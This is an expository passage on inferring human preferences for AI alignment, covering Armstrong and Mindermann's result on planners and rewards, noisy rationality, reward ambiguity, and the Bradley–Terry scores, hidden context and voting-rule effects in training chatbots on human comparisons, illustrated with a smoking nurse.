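Nobody is perfectly rational, so we might try to infer from behaviour both what a person wants and how they choose their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour alone can't settle both. They represent what a person wants as a reward function R, and how the person chooses as a planner p, a function that takes R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible, because we can choose a planner that returns π whatever the reward.

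Suppose the nurse smokes on her break. The table gives four pairs that explain this equally well, with not smoking worth 0 in each.

| Planner | Reward for smoking | What a machine serving that reward should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | Buy her cigarettes |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | Keep cigarettes away from her |
| Habit: smokes whatever the reward | 0 | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
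| Biased: counts the future at a quarter of its value | 2 now and −5 later, a total of −3 | Help her stop |

In the last pair, she wants to be healthy but gives the future too little weight. When someone offers her a cigarette, it seems to her to be worth 2 − 5/4 = 0.75, so she takes it, although by her own reward function she loses 3.

The perverse and biased pairs assign the nurse the same preference about cigarettes but differ on most other things. Explaining everything she does by a perverse planner implies that she hates her breakfast and her friends, and wants to be hit by the cars she avoids. A machine that served this reward function would act to ruin her life, even though it would predict her behaviour perfectly.

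The machine can't avoid a large loss by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about unreliable reward signals, which implies that whatever a machine does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose that buying cigarettes is worth either 1 or −1, that not buying them is worth the opposite, and that the machine has no evidence about which is right. If it picks the wrong action, it gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0, so its expected loss is 1 in either case, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

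This is an exact version of the emptiness problem. Earlier, we saw that any behaviour maximises some function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the person did. Here, any behaviour fits every reward function, even one that assigns −1 to everything the person did. A machine has to act on one of these functions, so the choice between them matters.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. We could choose among planners and rewards the same way. In 2015 Sezener proposed treating a person's values as whatever program generates her rewards, and searching for that program with a rule that favours short ones. *Desiderata for a model of human values* welcomes the attempt but calls the model "too general to be accurately tested".

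Armstrong and Mindermann show that the search would also fail to find the right pair. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any compatible pair lets us work out the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than that behaviour. But once we have a program for her behaviour, a line or two more gives us the habit planner with zero reward, or a rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever she does. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Reversing a planner and its reward takes only two minus signs, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the one it reverses.

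They argue less formally that the true pair is more complex, because it has to record every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of how these people plan would have to include this difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result doesn't depend on their conjecture about the true pair's complexity. That conjecture may be wrong, since a person's aims help to explain her behaviour, and the shortest description of the nurse's conduct may well mention her wish for health. The true pair could then be nearly as simple as the others. But we could still take that short description, call all of it "habit", and set the reward to zero, which would add almost no complexity. Simplicity may help us find the right mechanism, but it doesn't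 show which part of the mechanism is what she wants.

The results depend on the programming language, since we could invent one in which the true pair has a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This seems fair, because anyone who could design a language to favour the true pair would already have to know which pair that was.

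### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Most researchers avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The usual choice is noisy rationality, on which a person is more likely to take an action the better it is for her:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)).

Here Q(a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a, and the sum runs over all the actions b open to her. The number β measures how reliably she picks the best action. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost never makes a mistake.

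Suppose the nurse smokes on nine breaks out of ten, and β is 1. Then exp(Q(smoke) − Q(refrain)) = 9, so smoking is worth about 2.2 more to her than not smoking. This answer is definite, but it treats the one cigarette she resisted as her mistake. If her addiction worsens until she smokes on 99 breaks out of 100, the figure rises to 4.6, which implies that she likes cigarettes even more. Under this formula, someone who valued not smoking 3 points above smoking would smoke on only about 5 per cent of her breaks. The model allows for occasional lapses, but it cannot account for a person who fails in the same way nearly every time.

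This is the uniformity problem, except that the model assumes everyone chooses in the same way, whereas Bentham assumed everyone seeks the same thing. The model infers the wrong preferences for anyone who chooses differently, and bias is only one way people differ. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even researchers who allowed for people's limitations had assumed that a person's policy stays fixed. A new nurse who tries every dish in the canteen doesn't yet know which she likes, so her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu find in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the accuracy of the inferred rewards also depends critically on how far ahead the program assumes people plan.

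False beliefs also make it harder to infer what a person wants from what they do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that we can only partly infer from an agent's behaviour its model of the world, which includes its rewards and its beliefs about what causes what. A machine that watched Romeo drink the poison could misread what he wanted if it didn't know he falsely believed Juliet was dead.

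Economists use the same formula but often explain the noise differently. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the person always chooses the option that is best for her, but she knows things about it that the observer can't see. On this explanation, the nurse made no mistake when she refused a cigarette, and may have had a sore throat. Both explanations give the same probabilities, but a machine designed to help her on that particular day would need to know which was right.

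If we fix how a person's rewards lead to her actions, we can make definite claims about those rewards, but we rule out surprisingly little behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action some chance is noisily rational for some reward function. To find one, we can take the logarithm of how often she does each thing and call that its value. The paper adds that if she isn't noisily rational, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not be hers.

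We can give the model more content by requiring the same reward function to predict what people do when their circumstances change. Rawat and Rust report a study of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. The study inferred people's preferences about cars from their behaviour under those taxes, then calculated what would happen under lower ones. Such predictions can be wrong, so they test the model. But if the nurse smokes less when cigarettes cost more, we still don't know whether the higher price has reduced a pleasure or helped her resist a temptation.

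### What a fixed planner leaves open

Even if the planner is right, behaviour in a single environment doesn't determine the rewards completely. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), we can recover them only up to a "state-dependent potential". This means that if we assign a number Φ(s) to each situation s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, the person's behaviour stays the same. Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later.

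If γ is again 0.9, and Φ is 10 for the garden and 0 everywhere else, the nurse gets an extra 9 for entering the garden, loses 1 for each further minute she stays, and loses 10 when she leaves. If she enters, stays one more minute and leaves, the discounted total of these additions is 9 − (0.9 × 1) − (0.81 × 10) = 0. The total is 0 however long she stays, so the additions can't affect where she goes.

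A machine can serve the nurse in the same hospital without resolving this ambiguity. But if the program has attached the extra 9 to opening a certain kind of door, and she moves to a building where such doors lead to a cupboard, the machine would wrongly count opening them as a gain for her.

### How far a small error spreads

No model of human planning will be perfect, so we need to know how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give both an encouraging and a discouraging answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

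Hong and colleagues' discouraging result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a true planner that is as close as we like to the assumed one, but for which the inferred reward function is badly wrong. They do this by changing how the person behaves only at the exact actions in the data, such as a turn of precisely 12.3 degrees. They think this is unlikely to happen in practice, and it is hard to imagine a real driver with such a bias.

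The encouraging answer is a bound. It holds if both planners are "strongly log-concave" in the numbers that describe the reward function. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads her to switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × error in the planner,

where the planner's error measures how much worse the assumed planner predicts her actions than the true one does, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the rewards. If we halve the error in the planner, we halve the bound. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, but many natural biases satisfied it. In their tests on small grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, which included data from real people, small errors in the planner did not lead to large errors in the rewards.

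Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They prove exactly which errors in the planner keep the inferred rewards within a given distance of the true ones, and conclude that very mild errors can produce very large errors in the rewards. They also object to measuring the error by squared distance. A reward function multiplied by 0.001 is very close to its negative by that measure, although the two rank all policies in reverse order. A reward function multiplied by 1,000 is far from the original, although the two rank all policies the same way. Their own measure is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

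A small error in a planner's parameters, such as the discount factor, can lead to a large error in the values we infer. Suppose the nurse's discount factor is 0.9 but the program assumes 0.89. The program can then add 8.9 to the reward for entering the garden and subtract 1.1 for staying another minute and 10 for leaving, because these changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.89. At 0.9, they sum to 8.9 − 0.99 − 8.1 = −0.19. These figures use Φ = 10, but nothing in her behaviour limits Φ to that value. If Φ is 10,000, the error is −190, and a visit to the garden looks very bad when we evaluate it with her true discount factor.

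The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which excludes additions like these. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. A designer can make it true by allowing only a few kinds of reward, for instance by assuming that the nurse can care only about her health, money and cigarettes. Improving the planner then improves the answer. But the designer is again specifying what people can care about, which Russell's broad use of "preferences" was meant to avoid.

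### Watching more, and in more places

Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine knows the person's policy perfectly, so more observations of the same behaviour don't help. Observing the person in different circumstances resolves some of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that if people are noisily rational, we can recover their rewards up to a constant by watching them in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. The additions for the garden cancel only for one discount factor, so observing behaviour under a second one reveals them.

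Observing the nurse in different circumstances can also help show whether she is rational or biased. The evening before work, both the pleasure of tomorrow's cigarette and its harm are in the future. The biased nurse counts both at a quarter of their value, which makes smoking worth (2 − 5)/4 = −0.75, so she might pay a colleague to hide her cigarettes. The rational nurse who likes smoking would never do that. Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that infer such biases together with the person's preferences. This improves on assuming that everyone is noisily rational, and it works because the designer has decided which biases to consider.

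Observing a person in more environments can't distinguish a planner and its rewards from their reversal. If a planner p with rewards R explains what the nurse does in every environment, so do the opposite rewards, paired with a planner that responds to any rewards as p would respond to their opposites. She might hide her cigarettes because she is biased and wants to be healthy, or because she is biased in reverse and wants to be ill. We rightly dismiss the second explanation, but her behaviour gives us no grounds for doing so.

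The machine may also be part of her circumstances. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers two players, one of whom responds to the other. It aims to find a reward function that leads to roughly the same responses, rather than recover the responding player's exact rewards. Even this can be impossible if we see only one fixed pair of strategies. A shopping assistant that has always offered the nurse the same brands may therefore be unable to predict how she would respond to a different offer.

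### Asking her

The nurse could tell the machine that she wants to stop smoking. Such statements are often the best evidence, and they can cover things her behaviour never reveals, such as what she wants to happen after her death. But the machine still needs a planner that connects what she says to what she wants. Her words support the biased pair if she is sincere and knows her own mind, but not if she says them only because her colleagues disapprove of smoking. Companies also train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, and those choices are behaviour that a machine has to interpret too.

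Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own judgments can settle what they want. They cite studies in which people described their values differently when the questions came in a different order. In another study, people disagreed about which choices in Allais's problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These findings are a good reason not to treat one answer as final, but they don't make people's statements worthless. If a nurse has said for ten years that she wants to stop, and has paid for three courses to help her, her answer probably doesn't depend on the order of the questions.

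The harder cases involve conflict within a person. *Desiderata for a model of human values* argues that a single reward function seems to leave no room for an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. We can represent both desires by treating the craving as a bias in the planner and the wish to be rid of it as part of the reward. But for the man who is ashamed of his love of music, we would want to treat the shame as the bias and the love as part of the reward. Both interpretations fit everything he says and does. The machine therefore needs a filter on preferences, and choosing one raises the same difficulty that philosophers faced.

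### Keeping the uncertainty

Russell could reply that his machine can give each explanation some probability, rather than choosing one, and do whatever has the best expected result. Suppose it gives the rational pair a probability of 0.7, the biased pair 0.2, and the other two 0.05 each. If we value buying cigarettes by the rewards in the table, the expected value is (0.7 × 1) − (0.2 × 3) − (0.05 × 1) = 0.05, so the machine buys them. If the rational pair instead gets 0.6 and the biased pair 0.3, the expected value is −0.35, so it doesn't.

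This approach has advantages. A machine that can tell when a decision is close can ask the nurse before it acts, and it has a reason to avoid anything that would be terrible if one of the likelier explanations were true. It can also learn from her answers, or from seeing her hide her cigarettes, as long as the explanations predict different behaviour.

When two pairs predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour never changes their relative probability, which stays where the designer first set it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. It makes no practical difference which theory is more probable, because we can use either. The relative probability of the rational and perverse pairs does matter, because they predict the same behaviour from the nurse but imply that the machine should do different things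 for her.

The calculation also needs a common scale for the different reward functions. Multiplying the rational pair's rewards by 10 doesn't change the behaviour it predicts, but it raises the total in the second calculation from −0.35 to 5.05, so the machine buys the cigarettes. The designer has to decide how large the rewards are under each explanation, and the nurse's choices don't determine that either.

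Even the argument about the off switch depends on the planner. When the nurse reaches for the switch, she probably wants the machine off if she is roughly rational and on if she is perverse. Russell's machine will defer to her only if it starts out giving very little weight to perverse planners.

That assumption is easy to accept. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. We must therefore share some of these assumptions already, and a designer could try to build in as few of them as possible and learn the rest from data. Hardly anyone would object to a machine designed to assume that the nurse wasn't trying to get run over. But her friends might disagree about whether she smokes because she enjoys it or because she can't stop, and a machine that does her shopping would still have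 to decide whether to buy cigarettes.

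## Training on comparisons with a single score

Companies that build chatbots have to infer what many people want, and most rely heavily on asking people which of two answers to the same question is better. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### From two answers to a score

A language model starts out as a program that predicts how a text will continue. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe the three usual steps for turning it into an assistant in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers first train it on good examples of the task. Next they have it write pairs of answers, ask human raters to pick the better answer in each pair, and use the picks to fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score. Finally they train the language model to write answers with higher scores.

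The reward model links scores to picks by a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the chance that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the noisy-rationality formula with two options. If the scores are equal, raters pick each answer half the time, and if A scores 1 point more, they pick it about 73 per cent of the time. Developers look for the scores that make the raters' actual picks most probable. When raters compare only two answers, the fitted gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. If A wins three times out of four, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

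The formula assumes that one set of scores describes all the raters, who depart from it only through random noise. It also assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, A should beat C four to one, or 80 per cent of the time. Raters might not behave like this, so the model has some content.

In the last step, developers subtract a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the starting model, since the scores are reliable only for answers like those the raters saw. The system does best by multiplying each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

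Rafailov and colleagues saw that this calculation can be reversed. Any tuned model implies a score for each answer, equal to λ times the logarithm of the factor by which tuning changed the answer's probability, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that question. The constant cancels when we compare two answers, so developers can adjust the language model until its implied scores fit the raters' picks, without building a reward model. This method, direct preference optimisation, is simpler to run, but it still uses the Bradley–Terry formula to connect scores with picks, as *PAL* (2024) points out, so it keeps the same assumptions about people.

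### Four reasons for one pick

Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot how to stop smoking, and four raters compare two answers. The first picks answer A because she likes its tone. The second picks it because answer B lectures smokers, which he thinks is wrong. The third picks it because she found a mistake in B's advice about nicotine patches. The fourth picks it because it is shorter and he wants to finish his shift. All four have "preferred" A, and each pick raises its score in the same way.

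The emptiness objection applies because raters may prefer a response out of taste, moral judgement, concern for accuracy or haste, so knowing that they preferred A tells us little about what is good about it. The uniformity objection also applies, because the reward model puts all these reasons on one scale that everyone is assumed to share. Bentham said he was adding up pleasure, but nobody has specified what this scale measures. If B is kinder and A more accurate, the gap between their scores depends on how many raters happened to care about each quality, and nobody has decided how much accuracy should count.

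### A slight majority and a strong minority

The score also leaves out how much people care. Suppose 60 per cent of raters slightly prefer answer X, with a utility of 1 for X and 0 for Y. The other 40 per cent strongly prefer Y, with a utility of 10 for Y and 0 for X. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, X wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and its fitted score is higher than Y's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But Y has the higher average utility, at 0.4 × 10 = 4, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for X.

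Training can then exaggerate the majority's lead. If λ is 0.1 and the starting model wrote X and Y equally often, the tuned model should write X exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58, times as often as Y. It would then write X rather than Y about 98% of the time, though only 60% of the raters preferred X.

A preference theorist might object that we can't compare one person's 10 with another person's 1, because a utility function has no fixed unit. This is a fair objection to the averages, but it doesn't support the score, because counting every pick as one vote also compares people by treating all their preferences as equally strong.

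*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a case where the difference in strength is hard to deny. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poor students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for most students but may deprive poor students of their chance to go to college.

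### Hidden context and vote counting

Siththaranjan and colleagues call a student's income *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the picks but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity, mood and reasons are usually hidden too. The researchers prove that a reward model fitted to picks with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

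Suppose raters compare three answers equally often, and 60 per cent of them rank the answers X, Y, Z while the rest rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

X beats each of the others, but Y gets the highest score because it does so well against Z. If the developers had not included Z, X would have come first. The scores therefore depend on which other answers the developers included.

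They also give raters a reason to lie. If the larger group pretends to prefer Z to Y, Y's average falls to 40 per cent and Z's rises to 50, so X comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that vote counting ranks answers by their average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The ranking can be wrong when people disagree much more about some answers than about others, as they do about the grant.

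Collecting more comparisons won't solve this. If Y were worth only 1 to the people who favour it in the two-group example, everybody would make the same picks as before, but the average utility of Y would be 0.4, so X would be better by that standard. No method that uses only the picks can be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the higher average utility.

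### How much average utility can be lost

These examples assume that raters always pick what they prefer. If they sometimes waver, their picks partly reflect how much they care. Suppose the 60 per cent who slightly favour X pick it only 73 per cent of the time, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies for a gap of 1, while the others almost always pick Y. X then wins about 0.6 × 73 = 44 per cent of the comparisons, and Y gets the higher fitted score. But if the first group picks X more than five times out of six, X gets the higher score again, so more careful raters can lead to a worse result.

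Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the result can be. They assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a number β for how reliably people pick what they prefer. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any system could achieve to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

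Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. To see why, suppose 2.5 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while everyone else gets 0.01 from every answer except A. The few who love A nearly always pick it, and the many who slightly prefer something else pick A almost half the time. These effects cancel, so every answer beats every other in half the comparisons. The data give no hint that A is special, but its average utility is about 0.025, compared with 0.01 for the others.

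Training on a single score can do worse than this. If there is no limit on how far the system may move from its starting model, its distortion is at most the square of that bound, or about 6.4 when β is 5. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This happens when raters mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C. No scores fit all three pairs exactly, so the fitted scores are less accurate for A and B, which raters seldom compare directly. If the starting model hardly ever wrote C, the limit prevents the system from switching to C, and it has to choose between A and B using scores that may rank them in the wrong order.

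Gölz and colleagues constructed these worst cases to prove their bounds, so the cases don't measure how much utility existing chatbots lose. The same paper shows that an alternative called Nash learning never exceeds the unavoidable distortion. It searches for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average, without fitting scores. But it still relies on picks, so if everyone always picked what they preferred, it would also choose X over Y in the 60–40 example.

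### When no scores fit

A group of raters can have circular preferences even if each rater is consistent, just as a language model can when it draws on several rankings. Suppose two thirds of raters pick A over B, two thirds pick B over C, and two thirds pick C over A. Matching each result requires a gap of ln 2 between the two scores, so the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A would add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1. But these gaps must add up to zero, whatever the scores are. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), fitting then produces the scores whose predictions come closest to the data. Here those scores are all equal, so the model represents the raters as indifferent between the three options, even though two thirds of them agreed on each pair.

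Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that the problem depends on how finely a reward model distinguishes between answers. If it doesn't distinguish A from C, it must give them the same score, which removes part of the conflict but also loses real information about what people like. If it does distinguish them, the whole circle remains. In tests on three sets of real preferences, including people's rankings of sushi, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit. A reward model can't use the distinction that removed Maurice's circle, because it scores an answer without information about which alternative the rater turned down.

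### What researchers mean by "value"

Developers often describe this training as aligning a system with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed what researchers mean by that. They started from four highly cited papers, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of training assistants on human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central topic. Two members of the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

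| Finding | Share of papers | How often readers agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |

In addition, 91 per cent of the papers did not say which people's values they meant.

The last two rows of the table partly reflect how the reviewers chose the papers, since work that cites the main papers on human feedback will usually use preferences and maximise a score. Smart and colleagues don't find the last figure surprising. The first row is more informative, because nothing in the method prevents researchers from saying what they mean by values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, found something similar in 172 papers, most of which came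 from a general database search. They report that definitions of value alignment, where papers gave any, were diverse and often shallow.

Smart and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who trains on preferences must believe that values are static, individual and of a single kind. This doesn't follow, because Griffin's super-scale ranked different kinds of value without reducing them to one, and a researcher can maximise a score without believing that the score is what matters. The reviewers agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper assumed one kind of value or several, which suggests that most papers don't take a position.

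### What people ask for

Another way to find out what a score leaves out is to let people describe what they want in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, June 2026) analysed 1,500 such descriptions from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Respondents were asked to write two to five sentences telling an AI system how it should always behave. One researcher sorted the replies by the values they mentioned, and a second person independently checked a tenth of them, with only moderate agreement between the two.

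Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of a question, and some wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. A rater from the first group and a rater from the third could therefore disagree about which of two answers was more truthful.

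People disagreed about some features. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned whether an AI system should seem human, 57 per cent were in favour, 33 per cent were against and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned restrictions on what it may say, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent did not. Training on one averaged score would produce a system that seems somewhat human and is somewhat restricted, or one that matches what the majority wanted.

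The low figures for most values are weaker evidence of disagreement. People wrote about 40 words each and may not have mentioned things they took for granted, so someone who left out honesty may still care about it.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that choices between two answers can't capture conditions such as "never sound human, unless otherwise asked". That seems too strong, because a reward model scores an answer together with the question. If a user asks for a human tone, raters can prefer a human-sounding answer to that request and a plainer one to other requests. The model can't capture differences between raters this way, because its input doesn't include who made each choice.

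Finally, they checked 50 of the survey's chatbot conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one mistake. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to tell how often this happens, but they illustrate how training on users' choices could make a system less truthful even if every rater wanted the truth.

### Repairs

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, each answer's scores have an average and a variance, and the chance that an answer is picked follows the formula Mazeika and colleagues later used for language models' choices. A large variance is a sign that hidden context matters for that answer.

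They tested the idea on a public dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half. The reward models received no information about which question the raters had been asked. The researchers then took prompts that other people had written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

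| Comparisons used, and type of score | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range helped only when each answer was judged by its low end, which counts against any answer that does badly by one of the two standards. This caution is sensible when the disagreement is about harm, but it could be a mistake with the Pell Grant. Suppose that reading about the grant is worth 20 to the poorest fifth of students and −1 to the rest, and that leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Including it has the higher average value, 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, but its low end is −1, so a cautious system would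 leave it out. Developers still have to decide what to do when the range shows that people disagree.

Another repair is to fit a separate score for each criterion, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. This separates a rater's reasons, provided the developers asked about each criterion separately. But the system has to write one answer, so somebody must decide how much helpfulness can make up for a given amount of harm. If no exact weights are right, some answers will be incomparable, and the scores won't determine which to give.

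Developers can also fit separate scores for each group or person. *PAL* recommends a model from psychology in which each person has an ideal point among the possible answers and tends to prefer answers closer to it. With enough information about each student, a chatbot could then mention the grant to those who need it. Separate scores work well for tone and level of detail, but less well for restrictions on dangerous information, because the person who wants fewer restrictions may not be the one who gets hurt. Developers also have to choose the groups, and people in the same group can disagree. Even a score for one person averages over hidden context. The nurse may prefer strict smoking advice in the morning and indulgent advice when she craves a cigarette, and her score would mix the two.

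One could instead ask people how much each answer is worth to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to such numbers by ordinary regression does recover average utility. But this works only if the numbers mean the same thing for everyone, as Edgeworth had to assume of his smallest noticeable pleasures.

### A practical signal

Developers can reply that they never meant comparisons to be a theory of value. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A system trained on such judgments is also usually more useful than one that isn't. Smart and colleagues quote several researchers who make similarly modest claims. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on human feedback, wrote in 2022 that they had aligned it to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their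 raters and researchers. Burns and colleagues wrote in 2023 that we need not settle what human values are before training a very capable research system to avoid catastrophic outcomes.

This is a good defence against the charge that the method rests on a false account of what is good for people. It treats picks as Hausman treats preferences, as evidence that can be useful without being what makes an answer good. But picks are better evidence on some matters than on others. A rater's pick nearly settles which of two letters she would rather receive, but it is weak evidence of the right dose of nicotine unless she has looked it up. To use picks well, developers would have to send factual questions to people who can check them and treat matters of taste separately, and they can't sort the questions this way from unexplained picks alone.

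Leike and colleagues (2018), quoted by Smart and colleagues, make a bolder claim, that their approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as there is enough feedback. The defence can't support that claim either. It isn't true of pooled comparisons, though it may be true of feedback in general. People who think we should maximise average utility and people who think the majority should decide would want different answers about the Pell Grant, and the Borda count's answer can differ from both. A developer who fits one score to everyone's picks has adopted the Borda count as her rule for settling disagreements, even if she never meant to choose one.

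## Giving an AI system more than a ranking

Developers could give an AI system some account of why people prefer what they prefer, or set limits that no preference can override, instead of pooling people's choices without their reasons. Either addition might be too narrow for the variety of things people care about, or too loose to guide the system.

### Looking inside a preference

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) objects that economists treat a preference as a black box that takes in the state of a person and the world and returns a choice. This works well for predicting purchases, but it gives a machine no way to extend someone's values to a new situation. For example, American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, up to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress declared the air a public highway,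 and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The change made sense if landowners lost little by letting planes pass overhead. A machine that knew only that landowners preferred controlling the air to not controlling it couldn't have worked that out.

Sotala's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes the reward someone gets in a situation from the situation's *value*, the reward she can expect to reach from there. A brain that learns this way has to group situations that lead to similar rewards. Sotala suggests that our concepts do this grouping, and that our values are the concepts that come to carry a good or bad feeling of their own. The feeling can spread. Someone afraid of snakes may first refuse trips to the zoo and later dread any occasion when a friend might suggest one.

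A value-learning machine would first learn what a person finds rewarding, from food to moral approval. It would then map her concepts and the feelings that go with them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would predict how rewarding she would find living with it, and how she would then come to value it. Unlike a ranking, the map distinguishes liking from wanting, because Sotala tentatively counts what people like and leaves out what they want without liking. A cigarette that the nurse craves but doesn't enjoy wouldn't count, but keeping promises could, even on a day when she dreads the shift.

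Sotala's account differs from hedonism because it treats a feeling only as a marker of what someone values. The nurse can still care about promises for their own sake, so the account fits many different values. Its weakness is that it excludes so little. Sotala allows that any concept can be a value, and concedes the framework is too unspecific to make new predictions. It still has some content, since he mentions a finding he wouldn't have predicted from it: less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas.

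Predicting what someone will come to value is also risky, because people might value life in Nozick's experience machine once they were in it. As a safeguard, Sotala would have the learner check its plans against the person's present values, so that it can't rewrite her brain if she would object. But he also considers letting it nudge her, if her present values permit, towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy. That would encourage the kind of adapted preference Elster illustrates with the fox who decides that the grapes are sour. Sotala described this learner but did not build it.

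Stuart Armstrong had proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate wants from biases. He looked for preferences instead in the judgements people make as they think about the world. If the nurse thinks that a colleague behaved foolishly, or that she would enjoy some sushi, each thought is a partial preference. So is a thought about her own preferences, such as wishing she didn't want to smoke. Armstrong counted only judgements that people make, or would make, in reasonable situations, because drugs or brain surgery could get a person to endorse almost anything.

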